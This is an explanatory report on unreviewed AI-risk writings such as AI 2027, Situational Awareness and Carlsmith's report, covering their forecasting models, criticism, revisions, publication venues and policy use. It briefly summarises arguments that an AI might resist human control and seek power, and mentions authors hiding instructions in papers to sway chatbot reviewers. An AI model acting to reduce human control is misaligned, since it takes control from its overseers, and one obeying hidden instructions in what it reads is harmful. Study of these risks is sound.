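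Like the overview's war story, this one can feel more probable than it is, and the forecasters knew it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AIs would have the particular goals they have in the story. He added that any specific guess about their goals was unlikely to be right.

### What the two models take in and give out

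The dates in "AI 2027" come partly from two models published as supplements. One of them, the timelines model, estimates when a company will first have a superhuman coder. Its main input is the "time horizon", a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI with a time horizon of one hour at 80 percent reliability succeeds four times in five at programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

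The forecasters add their own estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and of how much harder real work is than METR's tests. The model then runs many simulations with different values and produces a spread of possible dates.

The year in the title was the single most likely one, not the median of that spread. The model's median with Lifland's inputs was December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes in the model. A forecaster can consistently think 2027 is the most likely year and still expect the event to come later, because much of the probability is spread over later years. Many readers missed this distinction, and in November 2025 the group added a note about it near the top of *AI 2027*.

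The takeoff model continues from the last milestone of the timelines model, a superhuman coder, which it assumes arrives in March 2027. It then estimates the time to each later milestone, ending with superintelligence in December 2027. For each step, the forecasters guess how long people would need without AI help, then shorten that time according to how much the AIs speed up research. If people alone would need ten years for a step and AIs made research 25 times as fast, the step would take about five months.

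Nobody has observed these steps, so both numbers are based on judgment. The group thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

### The criticism of the timelines model

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) examined the timelines model, including its roughly 300 lines of code, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal, a computational physicist with no special expertise in AI, did the work in spare time.

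The main objection concerned "superexponential" growth. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, which greatly changes the result. Suppose AIs can handle 15-minute tasks, the next doubling takes four months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours.

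| Starting point and target | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to a working year (13 doublings) | 52 months | 30 months |
| From 15 seconds to a working year (19 doublings) | 76 months | 35 months |
| To tasks of unlimited length | Never | 40 months |

On the accelerating curve, starting with AIs that are 60 times less capable delays the forecast date by only five months. The date therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and very little on what AIs can do today. titotal argued that the forecasters had not justified this choice, that the curve fit past data poorly, and that the model left out uncertainty about some inputs that strongly affected the result.

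There are reasons to expect some acceleration. An AI that can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one minute to two might require several. And if AIs eventually beat people at projects of every length, their time horizon will no longer be finite. But these arguments support only the general shape of the trend, not a particular starting point for the acceleration or the figure of 10 percent per doubling.

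Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication, and titotal called the forecasters helpful and open to criticism. Lifland had already released an improved model on 8 June, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. The forecasters replied that publishing an imperfect model let others see where their dates came from and gave critics something specific to improve on.

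Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique and reported that its writer had independently set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data and that the word "bad" in the critique's title was unnecessary.

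The forecasters later conceded much of the point about the curve, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would be enough to automate coding, and disagreements about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates.

In December 2025, eight months after publication, they also replaced a graph on the website because its curve of rising time horizons did not come from the model. The curve made the forecast look faster than it was. In early 2026, actual time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the real model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve. A referee who ran the code might have caught the error, though many referees never run a paper's code.

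### How the dates moved

The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly. Comparing them takes some care because the group also changed the milestone from a "superhuman coder" to a slightly less capable "automated coder". An AI system counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" must meet the same standard for research as a whole.

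| Revision | New forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Superhuman coder 1.5 years later in the model; 2027 still a serious possibility | Changes to the model |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | A new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents |
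| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two new ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) | Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic |

Some news reports gave a misleading account of the December revision. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually. A few months later, the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

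The August method starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers. If u is the present speed-up, U is the speed-up that would count as full automation, and d is the time in which u − 1 doubles, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo put u at 2, U at 20 and d at five months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. This calculation is much simpler than the old model, but it depends heavily on u, which nobody knows well. One METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who relied on AI were reluctant to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a speed-up of 1.04 would put full automation in spring 2030, and a speed-up of 4 would put it in September 2027.

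### The forecasts and events up to late 2026

*AI 2027* made many predictions precise enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as the story predicted. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. Their group later raised its estimate of the overall pace to 75 percent, then to a range of 70 to 90 percent.

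These averages combine very different measures. Revenue and test scores matter less than how much AI speeds up AI research, because in the scenario that speedup turns capable programs into superintelligence within a year. The group's own February estimate of the speedup was only 17 percent of what it had predicted, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the starting level.

The political predictions were less accurate. In "AI 2027", China merges its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, but in August the forecasters saw no sign of this. They also thought Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than OpenBrain has at that point in the story. They were closer on the gap between American and Chinese models, which they had predicted would be about six months and one index estimated at four.

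In November 2026, AI's effect on the speed of AI progress, the measure that had lagged furthest behind AI 2027's scenario, appeared to jump ahead of it. After 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 interviews, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

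The earlier complaint was that the model predicted progress too fast, but this time its prediction was too slow. Both errors suggest that the dates need wider margins than the forecasters gave them. The November revision also relies heavily on one assessment of one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

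Others read the same assessment as a sign that very rapid change had begun. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The researcher Ege Erdil remained more sceptical. In the podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but the two agreed that even a 20 percent chance called for a serious plan.

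Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 is also still unresolved. The evidence from Anthropic fits his idea that AI would accelerate AI research, but the acceleration it shows is well short of a decade's progress in a year. His prediction of nationalisation had not come true by late 2026, when Anthropic was selling shares to the public.

### Who read them

The clearest evidence that a senior official read either forecast is for *AI 2027*. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

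The remark is good evidence that the text reached him, though not that it changed his mind or any decision. Officials in the story reject a pause out of the same worry about China, but that worry was common in Washington long before *AI 2027* appeared, so Vance could easily have given that answer without reading it.

The evidence of influence is less direct for *Situational Awareness*. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes it as "widely read in policy circles" but names no official who read it. The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI came five months after the series appeared and is close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted. But the Manhattan Project comparison was already familiar in debates about AI, so it would take a citation, a draft or a statement from someone involved to show that he influenced the commission.

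## Why the authors did without peer review

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project did not publish through arXiv, journals or conferences. The other five texts appeared on arXiv, and no public record shows that any of them passed peer review in that form. The authors' reasons are harder to establish. An author's own statement is the best evidence of a motive. Other researchers' accounts of their field's habits are weaker evidence, because these authors may be exceptions. Inference from a text's length, subject or dates is weaker still, because a motive can be plausible without anyone having had it.

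### Papers for a wide audience

Hendrycks comes closest to explaining why he did without peer review. In a footnote to the abstract of "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", he writes that most of his work is for empirical AI researchers but that this paper is for a wide audience. He chose a "high-level and simplified style" because he thinks the topic is important for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat the note almost word for word in their overview, adding that they use imagery and stories. In the summary, they complain that earlier work was spread across many papers, often written for a narrow audience or about a single risk.

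These are the authors' own statements, but they concern readers and style. Neither footnote mentions a journal, a conference or a rejection, so we can only infer that the papers weren't sent for review because they were written for everyone. The inference is reasonable, since ICLR asks its reviewers whether a paper adds knowledge of value to the field, and a survey that restates known arguments and illustrates them with fiction would probably do badly on that question.

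Writers can reach a wide audience and still go through peer review. Boudry and Friederich published their reply to Hendrycks in a philosophy journal, and Boudry also wrote a popular version. Hendrycks also published a popular version, in TIME, and could have sent the longer paper to a journal.

Critch warned readers that *ARCHES* was far from final, and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* defended publishing an imperfect model by saying it gave critics something to improve on. These remarks suggest that the authors expected criticism after publication, but it is unclear from them whether anyone considered submitting the texts for peer review.

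### Length and genre

The overview's main text is about 40 pages long and the natural selection paper's is more than 30, but NeurIPS allows only nine pages, not counting appendices. The authors could have met the limit by moving material to an appendix, but most of the argument would have ended up there. *Situational Awareness*, at 165 pages, was far longer than anything a conference would review.

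Journals tend to allow longer papers than conferences do, and authors can also shorten their work. Kulveit and colleagues cut their preprint on gradual disempowerment to 11 pages for ICML, and Carlsmith cut his report by more than half for a book. Length explains why nobody sent these versions to a conference, but not why most of the authors never published a shorter, reviewed version.

Genre was a bigger obstacle, at least at first. Machine learning conferences mainly review new results, and ICML did not open a track for position papers until 2024, when five of the seven texts were already public. NeurIPS followed in 2025. Philosophy journals were open to conceptual arguments throughout, as Boudry and Friederich's paper shows, but *ARCHES*, with its 29 directions for technical research, would have been out of place in one. The story in "AI 2027" fits no academic format either, though its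 authors could have submitted the timelines model, the part titotal criticised most, as a separate forecasting paper.

Suitable reviewers can also be hard to find. Researchers who are setting up a journal for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argue that existing venues lack qualified reviewers for some kinds of work. They have a journal to promote, but their argument fits some of these texts well. A machine learning conference might have sent "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" to reviewers who didn't know Hamilton's rule and would have missed that Hendrycks had stated it backwards.

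### Speed

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI models. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, he complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. His figure is close to ICLR's timetable, and authors who have just missed a deadline must also wait for the next one.

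Speed matters most for the two forecasts. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and included predictions for the same year. If its authors had waited a year for a journal, they would have known whether those predictions were right before publishing them. Carlsmith, by contrast, was writing about the period up to 2070, so a few months' delay would hardly have affected his argument.

A wish for speed doesn't fully explain the lack of peer review, because authors can post a preprint and submit it to a conference on the same day. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it takes place. A researcher whose reputation depends on that attention has less to gain from the conference. Gleave was talking about machine learning in general, but his point applies to any preprint that people have already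 read.

Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described a more extreme attitude. He said someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. "AI 2027" doesn't fit this description, because its scenario was written twice. Publishing it in a journal would have meant giving up control over when it appeared.

### Careers, contacts and distrust

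David Krueger, the co-author of *ARCHES*, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, he listed their typical answers in a 2023 forum post:

1. They were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to.
2. They didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
3. They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

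Krueger was reporting what others told him, not explaining his own decisions about *ARCHES*. The list is useful testimony about the field, but it fits the seven texts poorly. People who write for the general public or for governments clearly want to reach more than their colleagues. Hendrycks usually writes for empirical AI researchers, so he must have had enough practice with their kind of paper, and so must Stuart Russell, who wrote *TASRA* with Critch. Carlsmith may have had less, but as a philosopher he could have tried a philosophy journal. The third answer could apply to anyone, and outsiders can't check it.

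Careers probably mattered more. Universities hire and promote people partly for their reviewed publications, whereas most AI safety organisations depend on donors, who can read a report and judge it. Carlsmith worked for a foundation when he wrote his report, Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm, and "AI 2027" came from its writers' own research group. A reviewed paper would have done less for any of them than for a young academic. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, but he was already so well known by 2023 that another publication would hardly have affected his career. This is inference, and it shows only that the authors could skip peer review without much harm to their careers.

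Some authors may also have distrusted the reviewers. Reviewing is unpaid, and overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. Transformer reports that ICML has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot. Reviewers may also be hostile. Krueger said that until quite recently most academics considered research on existential risk from AI "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

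An author in 2020 or 2021 could therefore have expected an unsympathetic reading, but the subject had become much more respectable in computer science departments by the time the later texts appeared. Fear of hostile readers is also an unlikely explanation in Carlsmith's case, since his employer invited sceptics to review his report and published their reviews.

| Text | Explanation that fits best | Evidence for it |
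|---|---|---|
| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | Hendrycks wanted a wide audience | His own statement about the audience; inference about review |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | The same, and a survey has few new results to offer a conference | The authors' own statement about the audience; inference about review |
| Carlsmith's report | Too long for a conference, and commissioned reviews already supplied criticism | Inference |
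| *ARCHES* | Few reviewers could have judged all 29 research directions | Testimony about missing reviewers; inference about this text |
| *TASRA* | Critch didn't present most of its ideas as new | His own statement about novelty; inference about review |
| *Situational Awareness* | Its forecast would date quickly, and Aschenbrenner had left research for investment | Inference |
| *AI 2027* | Its predictions began the same year, and no academic venue reviews such a story | Testimony about delays; inference about this text |

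### arXiv's 2025 rule

A similar survey written today might need peer review just to get onto arXiv. In *Attention Authors*, published on 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that a journal or conference must peer-review and accept computer science review articles and position papers before authors submit them to arXiv. Authors must include proof of acceptance, or moderators will probably reject the paper. The five texts on arXiv went up between 2020 and 2023, so the rule did not influence their authors.

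arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month, as 404 Media reported. Language models had made them easy to produce, and many were little more than annotated bibliographies. According to arXiv, this was technically not a new rule, because moderators had only ever accepted such papers at their discretion. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* partly supports this account. The list of what moderators typically accept includes research articles, theses and books but not review articles or position papers, while opinion pieces are among the things they typically refuse. They make exceptions, however. arXiv doesn't normally take textbooks, yet it hosts the one by Hendrycks.

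Under the announcement, a survey of the social impacts of technology still needs prior peer review. The Decoder reports that regular research papers, including those on the same subject, are unaffected.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" would almost certainly need peer review, because arXiv lists it under Computers and Society, a computer science category, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it a survey in their introduction. The natural selection paper is in the same category but is harder to classify. Hendrycks makes an argument of his own, which he could reasonably call research, but he reports no experiments or proofs and argues for a view throughout, so a moderator could equally call it a position paper.

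That moderator might never see the paper if it passed the first check. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, learned from a contact at arXiv that the initial filter considers only the title and abstract, and that a person then decides on the papers it flags. The word "overview" in a title would be an obvious reason to flag a paper. The title "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" contains nothing so obvious, though Hendrycks writes "we argue" more than once in the abstract.

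The rule especially affects arXiv's Computers and Society category. Elazar and Antoniak used a language model to classify papers from ten computer science categories, and it labeled 49.2 percent of those in Computers and Society as reviews, surveys or position papers, compared with 2.4 percent in computer vision. They warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because some of those papers will pass peer review and can then go on arXiv. The model may also have misclassified some of the research on social impacts that arXiv still accepts.

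Elazar and Antoniak also doubt that the rule will save moderators much work. Review papers were more likely to contain AI-written text, but other papers are so much more common that almost six times as many of them contained it.

arXiv introduced further restrictions in 2026, aimed at careless or excessive use of AI:

- **Bans.** In May, the chair of the computer science section announced that authors would lose access for a year if a paper contained clear proof that they had not checked what a language model wrote, such as invented references. 404 Media reported the ban, and Ars Technica (2026) added that offenders would also face a permanent requirement for later papers.
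- **Limits on numbers.** Since 1 October, nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once. Avasthi (2026), who criticises the limit, notes that rejected papers count towards it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap and explains that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier.

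The limit on the number of papers would hardly affect someone who posts one long paper a year, but the 2025 rule would, unless they published elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has offered to host the affected papers of Stanford authors and give them a DOI, and anyone can set up a website, as Aschenbrenner did. The rule may therefore push some surveys into peer review and others onto sites that do no screening.

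### Newer places to send such a text

Authors can get a position paper onto arXiv through the position-paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS, because acceptance there provides the proof of peer review that arXiv now requires. But Kulveit and colleagues posted their long preprint before ICML published the short version. If moderators classed such a preprint as a position paper today, the authors would need an acceptance before posting it. Readers would wait months, which is the delay Hobbhahn complained about.

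The planned alignment journal is meant to be faster. When its organisers announced it in early 2026, they hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, and expected to receive the first submissions in April at the earliest. They intend to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Reviewers will also write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining its audience, contribution and weaknesses, whereas readers of an ordinary journal learn only that a paper was accepted. Donors will fund the journal, as they do most of the field, but the organisers want an editorial board of respected researchers to take over editorial decisions.

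The journal might suit an argument like Carlsmith's, but probably not most of the other texts. It will begin with foundational research, such as theories of how AI agents behave and mathematical proofs of safety. When a reader asked about speculative philosophy, one organiser answered that a new journal in a technical field takes a risk if it publishes work judged by less objective standards. Another reader suggested adding summaries for journalists, but the reply was that popular coverage was not a goal and could even be a corrupting influence. A paper that Hendrycks wrote for everyone would therefore be a poor match.

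## How the texts reached researchers

Without a journal or conference to bring them readers, the seven texts reached researchers partly through web forums, their publishers' websites, a textbook and the reference lists of later papers.

### A study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues at Princeton examined several of these channels in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They treat people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They trace the ideas that brought the group together, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They also analyse four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

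Online community-building covers both forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a club, finds the forums, and decides on a career in AI risk. The student later takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. For such a reader, a forum serves much the same purpose as a journal, because new papers appear there and people discuss them.

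The seven texts fit this account fairly well. Hendrycks posted the overview's introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Open Philanthropy also published the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Critch announced *TASRA* on the Alignment Forum. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are forecasts. The part about prizes does not apply, because none of the seven began as a competition entry.

Several people were also involved with more than one of these texts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Aschenbrenner all reviewed Carlsmith's report and later wrote forecasts of their own. Critch thanked Soares, another reviewer, for long conversations about *ARCHES*. But the reviewers' estimates differed widely.

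Ahmed and colleagues mainly criticise the community for fusing moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and for remaining influential despite public criticism. In an abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they say that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims. It does help with some questions, such as why certain objections rarely come up, but is less important for judging whether a particular argument works. For example, titotal found the faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model by reading its code, and would have found them regardless of who wrote it.

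Funding for AI safety prompted the study. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said it began in 2022, as the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was rising to prominence. His foundation, the FTX Future Fund, gave large sums to AI safety. Some of its grants freed computer science professors from a term's teaching, and Ahmed thought they had accepted the money without asking what ideas lay behind it. The fund closed after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt. Ahmed had wondered whether the AI safety community might dissolve within a year, but it kept growing.

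Ahmed and colleagues examined only one community in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, the rival field of AI ethics, which focuses on present harms.

The study itself appeared in a 2024 special issue of First Monday, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Jenna Burrell, one of the two editors, told Hendrix that a conference had rejected one of Burrell's own papers and that other papers about power in AI were also proving hard to publish. The contributors reviewed one another's work, and Jacob Metcalf, the other editor, described the aim as a "supportive peer review process". The study therefore passed a form of peer review, but sympathetic colleagues did at least part of the reviewing, much as friends and colleagues commented on drafts of the seven texts.

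Both groups have complained about mainstream venues. In *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in computer science publications. Krueger said that academics had long regarded work on existential risk as fringe, which is compatible with Burrell and Metcalf's complaint.

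The abstract drew little response when someone shared it on one of the community's forums. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't identify its main point, and nobody discussed the criticism itself. Transformer later made a related but more sympathetic complaint, writing that safety researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

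### One text, from preprint to textbook

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" reached readers without a journal. It came out as a preprint in June 2023, and the Center for AI Safety later published a summary on its website and copied it to a forum. The summary replaced a shorter one that Hendrycks and colleagues had come to think insufficient. They wanted to make the research more accessible and their policy recommendations easier to share.

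The summary keeps the four categories and most of the remedies but leaves out some of the paper's caution. For example, it explains goal drift without Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that this is the most speculative part of the paper. It also reports that AIs have already developed instrumental goals "such as constructing tools", without mentioning that they did so in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Someone who read only the summary could easily think the evidence was stronger than the paper suggests.

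CRC Press later published the material in Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which opens with a chapter on the same four sources of risk. As with Carlsmith's book chapter, it is unclear whether referees checked this chapter in detail, and any review of the book came well after the preprint had gained its readership.

The Center for AI Safety also teaches a free online course based on the textbook. Other teachers assign the original papers, as the Johns Hopkins seminar did with "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". Students tend to assume that assigned reading has passed some kind of check, and they can't tell from a reading list whether it has, though a seminar is a good place to critique an unreviewed text.

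### Evidence, vocabulary or target

Researchers cite these texts for very different purposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing to build AGI, cite five of the seven in one paper.

| Text | What they cite it for | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | The claim that racing means giving up some safety | Evidence |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and *TASRA* | Lists of risks related to their own | Source of terms |
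| Carlsmith's report | The belief that a badly designed AGI might resist control and seek power | Example of a view |
| *AI 2027* | A prediction that the United States and China will race | Example of a forecast |
| *Situational Awareness* | The case for racing, which they reject | Target |

The lack of peer review matters most in the first row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on the claim that racing makes AI less safe, and they cite the overview among several works that have argued for it. The overview infers this claim from cases such as the Ford Pinto. That is a reasonable argument, but citing it doesn't make it stronger. In the last row, they cite the text only as an example of the view they criticise, and it contains that view whether or not it was peer reviewed. In their PNAS exchange about natural selection, Müller and colleagues used Hendrycks's preprint as expert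 opinion.

Individual terms have spread more easily than whole classifications. Chin lists the overview's four categories and *TASRA*'s six types among many other schemes, then adopts neither. Chin analyses six risks instead:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- sudden loss of control;
- gradual loss of control;
- environmental damage;
- geopolitical conflict.

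Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also draw up their own list, which includes a slow build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse. Both papers start from the older schemes.

### Two of the seven in the AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* is the clearest example of peer-reviewed work that includes these texts. It is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database of existing classifications of AI risk. A preprint came out in 2024, and the journal *Patterns* published an updated version in March 2026.

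The AI Risk Repository's researchers searched an academic database and seven preprint servers in April 2024. These searches, along with references and experts' suggestions, yielded 17,288 documents. Software ranked the documents by likely relevance, so the researchers had to screen only 7,945. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Later recommendations brought the total to 65 by March 2025 and 74 by the end of that year.

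*TASRA* was one of four "key papers" that the researchers used to test the search. They planned to stop screening only after finding all four. One was still missing when they met their other conditions for stopping, so they switched to a different ranking model, which placed it among the first two results. The preprint of *The AI risk repository* doesn't identify the missing paper.

The overview was included because experts recommended it. The search may have missed it simply because of its wording. A document's title, abstract or keywords had to contain "framework", "review" or a word beginning with "taxonom", and a paper that calls itself an overview might contain none of these.

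None of the other five texts is among the 65 documents in the preprint's list. Their absence is weak evidence of how influential they were, because the researchers wanted broad classifications and excluded work on a single kind of risk. That criterion would exclude Carlsmith's report and "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" regardless of their quality. The researchers also warn that including a document doesn't mean they endorse how it presents a risk, and the database doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is. Review by *Patterns* therefore covers how they collected and sorted the material, not the arguments in the 74 documents.

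Even in this systematic search, 40 of the 74 documents came from suggestions by experts or other contributors, although each still had to meet the criteria. The researchers had asked for suggestions from people who had written documents already included, among others. Texts that were well known among people who write about AI risk therefore had an additional chance of being included.

Unreviewed texts are also common in this literature. The journal version counts 26 preprints and 15 reports, together more than half of the total, along with 8 conference papers and 25 peer-reviewed articles. The count of peer-reviewed articles may be too high, because the March 2025 list also has 25 journal articles but gives a preprint-server identifier for eight of them. Some of the eight may also have a reviewed version, though the list doesn't show one.

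The MIT researchers built their repository's classification of causes from the 2016 paper by Yampolskiy that Hendrycks and colleagues cite for the labels in their overview. The MIT team chose the paper partly because other researchers had cited it often. Hendrycks and colleagues use its "environmental" label for AI races. When the MIT coders sorted real examples, they found that they always used this label to mean that nobody in particular had caused the harm, so it didn't help them classify intentions. Their final version sorts causes into humans, AI systems and "other". A race between companies could go under humans or "other", depending on how an author describes it.

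The database keeps adding work that builds on earlier entries. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added Chin's paper, which discusses both the overview and *TASRA*. A risk may therefore appear in many of the 74 documents partly because their authors read one another. The number of documents that mention a risk is a good guide to what people discuss, but it doesn't measure how many experts independently reached the same conclusion.

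### What citation counts can show

According to the preprint of *The AI risk repository*, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" had 225 citations on Google Scholar on 26 March 2025, the ninth-highest count among the documents in the repository. The most cited, a 2021 preprint on the harms of language models from the AI company DeepMind, had 1,106. *TASRA* is missing from the repository preprint's list of the 20 most cited documents, which ends at 122 citations, so it presumably had no more than that. The other five texts aren't in the repository, so the list doesn't cover them. These figures are more than a year and a half old, and the current ones are probably a good deal higher.

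By this measure, the overview was widely cited for a 21-month-old survey, but it was far from the most cited work in its field. Microsoft's preprint "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" received about five times as many citations in less than half the time.

A citation count includes every kind of use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper would add one citation to the overview, which they rely on, and one to *Situational Awareness*, which they attack. Google Scholar also counts citations from other preprints, so a high total can come partly from papers that no referee has read. The count also doesn't show whether the people citing a text read all of it or only the summary.

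Citation counts are least informative for self-published texts. The MIT researchers could not find seven reports by companies and other organisations in Google Scholar, so those reports have no citation figures. Google Scholar may also miss some citations of *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, and it doesn't count people who read a text on a forum, in a course or in a government office.

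## How the texts reached governments

Citation counts reveal little about what officials read, but some government documents have footnotes that show which texts the writers used and for which claims. The most useful example is *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the British government published in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the AI Safety Summit. The paper surveys what the most capable general-purpose models could do, how they might improve, and what harm they might cause through misuse, loss of control or wider effects on society. Its 279 notes cite Carlsmith's report, but not "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" or "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans".

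### The notes in the British paper

Four of the notes show how differently the government used texts of this kind.

| Claim in the discussion paper | Source in the note | What the source provides |
|---|---|---|
| Building safe AI, testing it and understanding its decisions are long-standing technical problems | "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a 2021 preprint by Hendrycks and others | A survey of research problems |
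| AI systems are likely to fail in new ways when they meet situations that earlier tests didn't cover | The section on limitations in "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 preprint | An account of what tests can miss |
| AI systems may steer society against its long-term interests, even if no developer intends it | The forum posts "What Failure Looks Like" and "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" | Descriptions of how this might happen |
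| A future AI might be disposed to reduce human control without any instruction to do so | Carlsmith's report and "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", a preprint that ICLR later accepted | Arguments for the claim |

The government cites Carlsmith's report at one of the most speculative points in its paper. It first claims that reducing human control would help an AI achieve many of the goals it might acquire by accident, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It then infers that an AI that consistently pursued such a goal might act against human control. Carlsmith argues for both steps at length, so citing him here is appropriate.

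The government cites Carlsmith's report in a note but leaves out his probabilities and doesn't mention the published reviews of the report. In one of those reviews, Garfinkel objects that training doesn't select goals at random. His objection applies directly to the government's inference, but a reader who followed the note and read only Carlsmith's report would miss it.

The government cites the forum posts only to show what a gradual loss of control might look like. That is a reasonable use of unreviewed texts, since a story can illustrate an idea without proving it. The second post, by Critch, describes a production web like the one in *TASRA*.

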